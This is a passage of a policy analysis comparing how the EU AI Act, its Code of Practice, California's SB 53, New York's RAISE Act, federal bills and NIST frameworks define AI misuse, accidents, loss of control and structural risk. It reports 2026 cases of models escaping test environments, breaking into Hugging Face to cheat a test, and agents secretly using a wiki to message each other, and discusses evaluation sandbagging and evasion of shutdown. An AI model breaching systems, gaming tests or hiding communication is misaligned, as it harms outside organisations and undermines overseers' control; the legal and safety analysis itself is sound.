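The Elcano analysis takes the researchers' definition (intentional practices that use AI to cause harm) and compares the Act with nine kinds of these. It found that the Act covers only one extensively, state surveillance and oppression, where it bans practices such as social scoring. It found partial coverage of disinformation, fake and abusive content, fraud, and cyber offence, and no direct coverage of the other four: biological and chemical weapons, deliberately released "rogue" AI, autonomous weapons, and concentration of power.

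The institute's rating understates the coverage of biological and chemical weapons. It put them in the lowest group because only the general duties for models with systemic risk apply to them. But CBRN risk is one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess, with tests and risk tiers. The Code does not require anyone to treat fraud as a systemic risk. For the most capable models, the coverage of weapons is therefore more specific than the coverage of fraud, which the institute rated higher. The rating for abusive content is also out of date, because it predates the EU's 2026 ban on "nudification" systems.

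The institute accepts that many of the gaps are deliberate. Scams, cyberattacks and bioweapons were already illegal, and the legislators did not want to ban them twice. Its main worry is that other countries might copy the AI Act without the rest of EU law, a concern that matters less to people in the EU. The gap for personal use does matter there. The Act does not bind people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so it constrains a malicious individual only through the safeguards it requires of companies.

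### Accidents in three sets of rules

Suppose a hospital uses software to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. The software misreads a patient's symptoms, and the patient dies. Researchers would call this an accident, because neither the software's makers nor its users intended it to behave that way. EU law deals with the same event in three places.

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must meet a set of requirements. One of these, in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, is that it must be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies". This requirement comes closest to the engineering problems that AI safety researchers had in mind when they adopted the word "accident".

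After the death, the relevant term is "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

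This definition depends on the result, so a software fault and a deliberate attack can both lead to a serious incident, even though the research categories separate them by cause. Elaine Herzberg's death in the Uber crash would meet the definition on any of the three readings of that case, although the EU regulates cars mainly under separate rules. A system that behaves alarmingly without hurting anyone does not meet it, though researchers would study that behaviour as a warning of worse to come.

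Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. Under Article 55, a company whose general-purpose model poses a systemic risk must also report such incidents, in its case to the AI Office and "without undue delay". In the Code, Samwald and colleagues set specific deadlines for these reports, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

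| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

The second row is an addition to the Act's list, which does not mention cybersecurity. The first report describes the harm and the chain of events. A final report, due within 60 days of the company resolving the incident, must also analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This makes sense if the aim is to hear about failures early, but a report alone therefore does not establish whether anyone was careless.

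The third place is compensation, where the relevant word is "defect". The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. The patient's family would have to show that the software was defective and caused the death, but not that its maker was negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, and a recital extends that to some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. So a nurse's predictable mistake can be misuse under the AI Act and also help to prove a defect.

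Negligence still matters outside that directive. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company that suffers damage usually has to prove fault under national law. In 2022 the Commission proposed another directive that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. Negligence also affects fines, because under Article 101 of the AI Act the Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model only for breaking the rules "intentionally or negligently".

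The law partly answers David Krueger's complaint that dividing harms into "accident" and "misuse" leaves out negligence, because it does not have to choose one label for an event. A regulator can treat a hospital death as a serious incident, the family can claim that a defect caused it, and a court can still ask whether the maker was careless. But none of these laws alone covers everything researchers called accident risk.

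### Loss of control and its causes

Researchers worry about loss of control mainly because of misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. The Code instead defines the risk by its result, which is that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model.

This definition makes the risk easier to test. Evaluators can tell a model to stop mid-task, or try to retrain it, and record whether it complies, without having to agree on whether a machine can want something. The definition also covers failures unrelated to a model's goals, such as a broken shutdown mechanism. A regulator may reasonably prefer this definition for both reasons.

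The definition says much less about why people would lose control. The next sentence names misalignment as one possible source of the risk, along with deception, power-seeking and self-replication, and the appendix lists misalignment with human intent first among model propensities. A company therefore has to consider misalignment, but only as one of several possible causes, whereas much of the research treats it as the central explanation.

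The cause matters again when somebody runs a shutdown test, because evaluators need some idea of whether the model is trying to mislead them before they can trust the results. The test is informative only if the model would behave the same way when nobody is testing it. The Code's glossary defines deception to include a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming, and evaluators must try to minimise that risk.

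The word "direct" also leaves room for argument. If a programmer asks a model for secure code and it secretly inserts a flaw, the programmer can still switch the model off at any moment. On a broad reading, this is a loss of control because the model does not reliably follow directions, but a chatbot that keeps inventing references might then qualify too. A narrow reading, under which people must be unable to correct or stop the model, excludes the chatbot but also excludes the secret flaw until much later.

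Apollo Research, a safety organisation, says that policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of "loss of control", even though the term appears in the Code and in Californian law. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who work there, try to reduce this uncertainty by distinguishing degrees of loss of control. Degrees would help because a model that ignores one instruction calls for a different response from a model that nobody can ever switch off.

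The Code's definition also concerns one model at a time. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that safety researchers' concerns range from a model that quickly escapes to a gradual process in which people lose their influence. If thousands of organisations each hand decisions to an obedient system, people may lose control of the outcome even though every model still has a working off switch. Barrett and colleagues borrow a safety engineering method that looks for the causes of accidents in how a whole organisation controls a process. This is close to the structural view of risk, which the Code's definition does not require companies to consider.

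### The models that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Days later, Anthropic reported that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had also taken over a disused German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another.

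Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July. Its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August, and that month it used them to demand information from leading developers, more than 30 of them according to MLex (2026). Constantin (2026), citing Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

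No formal investigation had begun by 6 December. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson saying that the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or January.

Misuse describes these cases poorly. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as strongly believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The AI Act's wider sense of misuse does not fit much better, because OpenAI was testing its own models for the purpose it had chosen.

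They were accidents in the researchers' sense, because the models did something their developers had not intended. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor. Its entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the Hugging Face breach to a malfunction, but the entry is AI-generated and is not an official OECD view. "Malfunction" is also a slightly odd word for models that pursued a goal so skilfully.

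Whether the Hugging Face breach was a "serious incident" depends on the text applied. Nobody died and no customer data was stolen, so the breach meets the AI Act's definition only if breaking into a company's servers seriously harmed its property or had another result the Act lists. It fits the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach much more easily. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, so their voluntary commitments are clearer than the statute on this point.

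The wiki case is harder to classify. OpenAI called it misalignment and filed an incident report, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that misalignment that causes no measurable harm has no obvious reporting deadline. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, and it is unclear which duty OpenAI was fulfilling. Outside researchers had discovered the agents' activity, which shows a basic weakness in any rule that relies on a company to notice its own incidents.

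Loss of control is probably the best fit among the Code's four risks. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI plainly failed to direct its models, but nothing it disclosed suggests that it was unable to shut them down. The wiki case may be the stronger example, even though it did less damage, because for two months nobody knew there was a reason to shut the system down, so being able to do so was of little use.

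Experts cited by Tech Policy Press saw both a loss of control and a cyberattack in the Hugging Face breach. The Code's definition of cyber offence concerns "enabling" attacks and mentions malicious actors, and the breach involved none. But the words "this includes" introduce the mention of malicious actors, and the glossary says that such lists are not exhaustive, so an attack by a model alone could count. A signatory has to assess both risks anyway, so the Commission could find that a company's risk assessment had been poor without choosing one label.

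According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own technical report shows that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. This sounds like negligence in ordinary language, but to fine OpenAI, the Commission would have to show that it negligently broke a rule that applied at the time, and the AI Act has an exemption for research.

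### Does the research exemption apply?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI has said that an unreleased internal research model was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. If the exemption covers that model, the duties to assess its risks and report its incidents may never have applied.

The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. That describes a company that chooses to test its product among the public. A model that gets out against the company's wishes fits the definition poorly, even when it reaches real-world servers such as Hugging Face's.

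The Commission has better arguments. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face case, had been released and was available in Europe. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, argues that this gave the model's provider duties under the Act. The Commission also told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines list use in internal processes as an example. Recital 97 limits this to processes that are essential to a product or service or that affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. A recital may influence a court but does not by itself bind a company.

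The Code is of limited help to the Commission. Its signatories recognise that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and they promise to use measures such as sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model) to stop a model from escaping. But the Code is a means of showing compliance with the Act, so if the Act does not apply to a model, a company can argue that its promises about that model are not enforceable.

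The Commission's case looks strongest for a released model. Lawyers have reason to doubt that the Act applies to a model that nobody decided to release. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. This is persuasive as a description of what a sensible law would do, but weaker as a reading of Article 2(8), which depends on whether a model has been placed on the market and does not mention escape.

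The same boundary causes the opposite problem for academics. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that researchers who publish a model alongside a scientific paper may have to comply with the Act, even though it is meant not to interfere with science. A university group that shares a fairly harmless model could therefore take on duties that a large company avoids by keeping a dangerous model to itself.

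Politicians disagree on whether the law needs to change. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that it would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover models that escape. He also called the Commission's plan to judge incidents case by case "not enough for legal certainty".

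Lawyers also disagree about what the AI Office could do if the Act applies. Barry Scannell of the Irish firm William Fry told MLex that the Office cannot restrict models and that its power ultimately amounts to fines. But WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, says that in serious cases the Office can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the penalty for a provider that refuses the request is a fine. In any case, a recall would do little about a model that was never placed on the market.

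## Which AI risks do American statutes define?

The American statutes on the most capable AI models define only one kind of risk, catastrophic risk. In California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the term covers a model assisting with CBRN weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. These count only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Neither law covers structural risk, and both cover fewer kinds of misuse and accident than the earlier California bill.

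### The executive order of 2023

The American definitions go back to *Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023). An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, not a statute, so a later president can cancel it. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

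The order gives three examples of what such a model might do: make it much easier for non-experts to build, obtain or use CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws, or permit the evasion of human control through deception. The order introduces these examples with "such as by", so other dangerous abilities could also count. The White House commitments three months earlier had not included deception.

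Training a model to refuse dangerous requests did not exclude it from the definition. Paul Scharre, writing for CNAS (2023), a national security think tank, explained that other people can easily remove such safeguards with further training, often for a few hundred dollars.

The definition depended on what a model could do and did not require anyone to estimate casualties. The duty it triggered was modest. According to the law firm Covington (2023), the Commerce Department had to require companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models that met the definition to give the government certain information on an ongoing basis.

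The order's opening sections also cover structural effects, warning that irresponsible use of AI could displace workers and stifle competition, and that dominant firms might use their chips, computing power and data to disadvantage competitors. The definition does not include these concerns, so developers did not have to report on them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

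### From "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk"

State legislators added thresholds of harm. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He signed a successor, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. Both texts are in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

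New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026. The amendment, New York State Senate bill *S. 8828*, repeals the original article and replaces it with one that uses California's definition of catastrophic risk word for word.

| | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined term | Dual-use foundation model | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
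| Casualties | No number | "Mass casualties", without a number | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | Same as SB 53 |
| Damage | No number | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion, not counting a fall in share values | Same as SB 53 |
| Listed conduct | Help with CBRN weapons; cyber operations; evasion of control by deception | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; conduct under limited supervision that would be a crime | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; an unsupervised cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; evasion of control | Same as SB 53 |
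| Anything not on the list | Can count | Can count, if comparably grave | Does not count | Does not count |
| Main duty | Give the government information | Take reasonable care; keep the ability to shut models down; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 15 days | Same, but report within 72 hours |
| Status in December 2026 | Revoked | Vetoed | In force | Signed; in force from 1 January 2027 |

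All three state texts target models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. SB 1047 also set a training-cost threshold of $100 million. SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead reserve their heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

| Type of risk | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
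| Misuse | Weapons; cyber operations | Weapons; precise instructions for cyberattacks | Weapons |
| Accident | No example | Conduct that would be a crime of recklessness or gross negligence | No clause for ordinary error |
| Loss of control | Evasion by deception | Conduct under limited supervision that would be an intentional crime | Evasion of control; unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes |
| Structural risk | Outside the definition | None | None |

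The sorting is approximate, because a criminal can deliberately have a model carry out an attack on its own, which is both misuse and unsupervised conduct.

Help with weapons changed less than any other part of the misuse category. All four texts cover a terrorist who gets expert-level weapons help from a frontier model. SB 53, however, excludes information that is available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a library.

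The definition of cyber misuse narrowed far more. SB 1047 covered a model that attacked critical infrastructure itself or gave "precise instructions" for doing so. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a gang used a frontier model to write ransomware and choose targets, approved every step, and shut down a region's hospitals, researchers would call it misuse. But because the gang supervised the model, the clause apparently would not apply. It would apply if the gang had told the model to attack and then left it unsupervised.

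A court might avoid this odd result by deciding that supervision is "meaningful" only if the supervisor is trying to prevent harm. SB 53's findings, which explain the law's purpose much as recitals do in EU law, mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a concern. The clause is also wider than SB 1047's in one respect, since the target no longer has to be critical infrastructure.

SB 53 also covers fewer accidents than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 included conduct by a model under limited supervision that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. SB 53 includes only conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft. Suppose a model running a chemical plant misreads a sensor and releases a gas that kills 60 people. A human operator who made the same honest mistake would be guilty of none of these crimes, so the accident falls outside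 SB 53's definition unless the model was also evading control. Under SB 1047, a court could have considered whether the error resembled gross negligence, although it is hard to say what negligence means for a machine.

SB 53 covers evasion of control in a separate clause, which applies even if the model deceives no one, whereas the executive order's example required deception. An early print of the original RAISE bill, which the New York State Senate still hosts, required developers to test whether a model could "evade the control of its large developer or user", and SB 53 uses nearly the same phrase. The two legislatures were probably borrowing from each other, or from a common source, before New York adopted California's whole definition.

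California's findings also refer to catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", which are two of the three risk groups in the international safety report that Yoshua Bengio chaired. The statute does not mention the third group, systemic risks. New York's findings repeat most of California's sentence but stop at "catastrophic risks" and name none of the groups.

### Does anything structural survive?

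Neither definition covers structural risks. SB 53's findings mention competition once, as something that greater transparency can advance. Both laws also exclude risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", which rules out many military cases, including Zwetsloot and Dafoe's submarine example.

The statutes' duties come a little closer to covering structural risk than their definitions do. A large developer's safety framework must describe the company's internal governance, its use of outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Hendrycks and colleagues would count these as remedies for organizational risk. Uber's self-driving unit, which had no formal safety plan, would have breached a duty of this kind. New York also requires large developers to file statements naming their main owners. These could help show who controls the industry, though the law does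 not require anyone to assess that control as a risk.

Neither law stops a race between developers. Suppose a company's framework promises two months of testing for each model, and a rival is about to launch. The company may cut the period to one month if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Some companies might be too embarrassed to make such a change publicly. But each company writes its own limits, so the laws set no minimum to keep competition from weakening them.

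SB 1047 would have gone further by prohibiting every covered developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what its rivals were doing, though it did not name the race between developers as a risk either.

### More than 50 people, in one incident

The thresholds in the two state laws are far below the tens of thousands of deaths that Shevlane and colleagues gave as an example of extreme harm. Fifty-one serious injuries are enough under SB 53. The law defines a risk that developers must assess before any harm occurs, so the threshold only determines how severe a possible incident must be to belong in the assessment.

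The words "arising from a single incident" exclude much more than the numerical thresholds do. If a model runs scams unsupervised and takes $20,000 from each of 100,000 people, the total is $2 billion, and "theft by false pretense" is on the list. But neither law defines "single incident", so a developer could argue that these are 100,000 separate incidents, and a prosecutor could reply that one campaign by one model is one incident. SB 1047 avoided this argument for cyberattacks by including a "series" of them.

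Slower harms fall more clearly outside the definition. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to people in different towns over a year might injure hundreds, but the injuries would happen in separate incidents and involve none of the listed conduct. The employers who all screen applicants with the same biased model are even further from meeting the definition, since nobody dies, no property is lost and discrimination is not listed conduct.

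Neither law counts a fall in share prices as damage to property, either. This matters for systemic risk in the financial sense, because falling share prices would be the most visible loss if AI trading systems set off a market crash.

The reporting rules in SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out many near misses. Under both, a "critical safety incident" mostly requires death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The exception is when a model, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user".

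Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. SB 53 would therefore have required OpenAI to report the breach only if it counted as harm from a catastrophic risk or if the models had deceived the company in the way the statute describes. SB 1047's broader wording fits the case more easily.

But SB 53 is clearer than EU law about unreleased models. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and send the state a summary of these assessments, by default every three months. A company in California can't avoid this duty by arguing that its model was never on the market, an argument that might work under the EU's AI Act.

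### Why drafters chose numbers and lists

American courts can strike down a penal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. SB 1047's final category of critical harm, "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity, would have been an obvious target for such a challenge. Both later laws omit this category. The drafters may have removed it for this reason, though this is a guess. A closed list does leave companies less room to dispute what the law covers.

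The definitions are still partly vague despite the numbers in them. A developer has to decide whether a risk is "foreseeable and material", whether assistance is "expert-level" and whether human oversight is "meaningful". Two careful companies could easily disagree on all three.

A better reason for the thresholds is that harm from a single disaster is easier to prove. Investigators can count the dead, estimate the damage, and usually reconstruct what happened. If a thousand companies cut jobs over five years, it would be very hard to say how much of the loss any one model caused. SB 53 shows a similar preference for what can be verified in its definitions of which companies it covers. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to those definitions each year, aiming for ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training a model, and that outsiders can verify.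 Computing power and revenue meet these criteria much better than a term like "dangerous" would.

Political bargaining also shaped the laws, but it changed the duties more consistently than the numbers. Fortune (2024) reported in August that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, had amended it after industry objections but had not conceded everything. Wiener called it a "light-touch bill". Newsom vetoed it a month later and appointed a working group, which published its final report in June 2025.

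Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee describes the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor". The duty to take reasonable care and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models were already gone when amendments to SB 53 itself cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York followed a similar course. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace it with California's text, and the compromise replaced much of the bill. The early version had set the threshold at 100 casualties and prohibited companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law has a lower threshold, so it covers more disasters, but it omits the prohibition. Maximum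 penalties fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

The safety frameworks that New York and California require are nearly identical, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes them as identical. However, New York asks a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter, while California asks how it "approaches" them.

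SB 53 and the RAISE Act narrow misuse and accident risk, by the five outcomes used for these comparisons. The laws do not weaken either category, because a large developer that ignored catastrophic risk would break the law. But a developer can comply by publishing an honest framework and following it, even if it releases a model that SB 1047 would have kept off the market.

### Too speculative or too narrow?

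In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others he had signed in the previous 30 days, which dealt with "specific, known risks". But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

He also objected that SB 1047 covered too little. By concentrating on the largest models, it could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He added that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and does not take the setting into account either. The legislature only acknowledged in the findings that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic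 risks in the future and that the state may then need more legislation. SB 53 leaves his objections largely unanswered but imposes much lighter duties, so the duties probably mattered more to its passage than the veto message suggests.

Other critics wanted lawmakers to address harms that are already happening. *Testimony* (2026), written for a New York Senate hearing in January, accepts that the state must regulate crises with 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but argues that this framing leaves out "real and current harms" and calls for controls on systems of all sizes. A June 2024 California State Assembly analysis quoted AI company employees whose worries ranged from inequality and manipulation to loss of control, but SB 1047's definition covered mainly loss of control.

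The legislators' best answer is that one statute does not have to cover everything. Newsom's other bills dealt with deepfakes, privacy and similar problems, and rules on hiring would be out of place in a law on mass-casualty events. But this answer works only for harms that have a law of their own. No definition in these texts covers competitive pressure on safety testing, which could make the catastrophes in SB 53 more likely.

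### The federal proposals of 2026

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law without a casualty threshold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, counts a system as superintelligence if it does at least as well as people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks, or "can easily be modified" to do so. The phrase about modification closely resembles one in Executive Order 14110. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing the US government. This second test covers both loss of control, where the system acts for itself, and misuse, where somebody directs it.

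A bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), it would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

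Cappelletti describes superintelligence as a system that "exceeds" human ability, but the sponsors say "match or exceed", a lower threshold. The best models of late 2026 already match skilled people at many cognitive tasks, so it is unclear which of them the ban would allow.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes a similar objection to the bill's list of "precursor" traits, which would make a system illegal before it became superintelligent. The magazine argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. According to the sponsors' summary, which does not list the precursors, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". OpenAI's models had shown the second capability at Hugging Face two months earlier.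 Supporters of the bill see that as a reason to act now, but it also means that a company's product could become illegal because of what it is able to do, even if it has never done any harm.

The definition does not mention competition, but a pause is the most structural remedy in any of these texts because it would stop all the leading American developers at once, so none would fall behind another by being careful. The summary also calls for international agreements and export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, which Congress cannot do alone.

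Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's report of October 2026. That would make it much harder for the government to intervene than under the Sanders and Casar bill, which would require a developer to get permission first. The word "imminent" would also exclude dangers that build up slowly. The draft would override some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

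Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026, and Cappelletti considers the ban unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. In March, Sanders had also introduced a bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Executive Order 14409 of 2026 comes closest to a federal successor to Biden's definition. The Congressional Research Service describes it as expanding voluntary national security oversight of "covered frontier models" without requiring a licence or advance clearance.

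California's SB 53 is therefore the only one of the state texts in force. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date of New York's law. Some New York legislators already want to go further. LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) summarises a bill by Senator Andrew Gounardes that would require the state to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The bill would keep the definition of catastrophic risk but restore some of the duty removed during the bargaining. It went to a Senate committee in May 2026.

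## What did standards, company policies and Chinese guidance make of the categories?

Standards, company policies and Chinese guidance all cover misuse, but they differ most on loss of control. NIST, the US standards agency, left loss of control off its 2024 list of generative AI risks, then defined a version of it in October 2026. The international standards let each organisation decide whether to name it. Companies barely mention it in their rules for users, but they do cover it in the frameworks they write for their own models. A 2025 Chinese framework includes a warning that AI may one day compete with people for control.

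The texts disagree partly because they sort risks by different things. Lists of AI risks may go by subject, by whose intent or action caused the harm, or by who suffers it, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of AI experts in San Francisco. Misuse and accident are causes, so a text that sorts by subject or victim has to split them across its own categories, even if its drafters leave nothing out.

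### NIST's two lists

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) sorts harms by who or what they affect: people (individuals, groups or society), organisations, or "ecosystems", such as the global financial system or the natural environment. A stolen identity and a wrongly refused loan both count as harm to a person, though researchers would call the first misuse and the second an accident. The framework is voluntary, and an organisation that adopts it works through four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

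NIST had heard from safety researchers before it settled on this. UC Berkeley's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 2nd Draft and Initial Draft Playbook* is a letter from researchers who had already commented on three earlier documents, starting in September 2021. But the framework is meant for AI laboratories and also for organisations such as banks and hospitals, which can usually say who might get hurt without a theory of AI systems' goals.

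President Biden's 2023 executive order told NIST to write a companion for generative AI. NIST published it in July 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the generative AI profile or AI 600-1. It lists 12 risks in alphabetical order. A footnote offers "one possible way" to group them, which NIST says it derived partly from *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim edition of the international safety report, published two months earlier.

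| Group in the footnote | Risks |
|---|---|
| Model failure | Confabulation (confident false statements); dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; harmful bias and homogenization; value chain and component integration |
| Misuse by people | CBRN information; data privacy; human-AI configuration; information integrity; information security; obscene or abusive content |
| Societal | Data privacy; environmental impacts; intellectual property |

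NIST included the researchers' grouping, but only as an optional addition, and it fits the 12 risks badly. "Human-AI configuration" covers people who trust a system too much, avoid it without good reason or become attached to it. It would include the recruiter who rejects applicants unread because the software ranked them low. That recruiter means no harm, so NIST's "misuse by humans" is closer to the EU AI Act's foreseeable misuse than to "malicious use", the equivalent given in the footnote.

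The societal group covers little. Elsewhere in the profile, NIST describes risks that go beyond any single system, including effects on labour markets and "algorithmic monocultures", such as many employers relying on one hiring model. Neither is one of the 12 listed risks. The closest entry is homogenization, where NIST warns that a model can become a single point of failure, but the footnote puts this under model failure. A reader who works from the footnote will look for a fault in the shared model and may not ask why everybody depends on it. Competition between developers is also missing from the list.

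### Why loss of control was missing

NIST limited the profile to risks already supported by evidence and set aside "speculative risks" from more advanced systems, but it applied this rule unevenly. The section on CBRN weapons begins "In the future", and NIST acknowledged that, in recent research, models had given people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine. Weapons may have stayed in because the executive order had singled them out, but the order had also singled out models that evade human control.

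The April 2024 draft of NIST AI 600-1 put misalignment and deceptive behaviour by AI systems under human-AI configuration, according to a law firm's summary, Sheppard Mullin's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of AI smarter than people, argued in its *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) that misalignment should be a separate category, because it needs different tests and precautions and can arise without anybody interacting with the system. NIST instead removed misalignment from the definition of human-AI configuration.

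Under the five outcomes, loss of control counts as dropped from NIST's profile. NIST had some reason to wait, because MIRI had conceded that the systems of the time lacked many of the abilities that would make misalignment a serious danger. But a company that used the profile as its checklist in 2024 had no entry for the risk that a model might resist correction.

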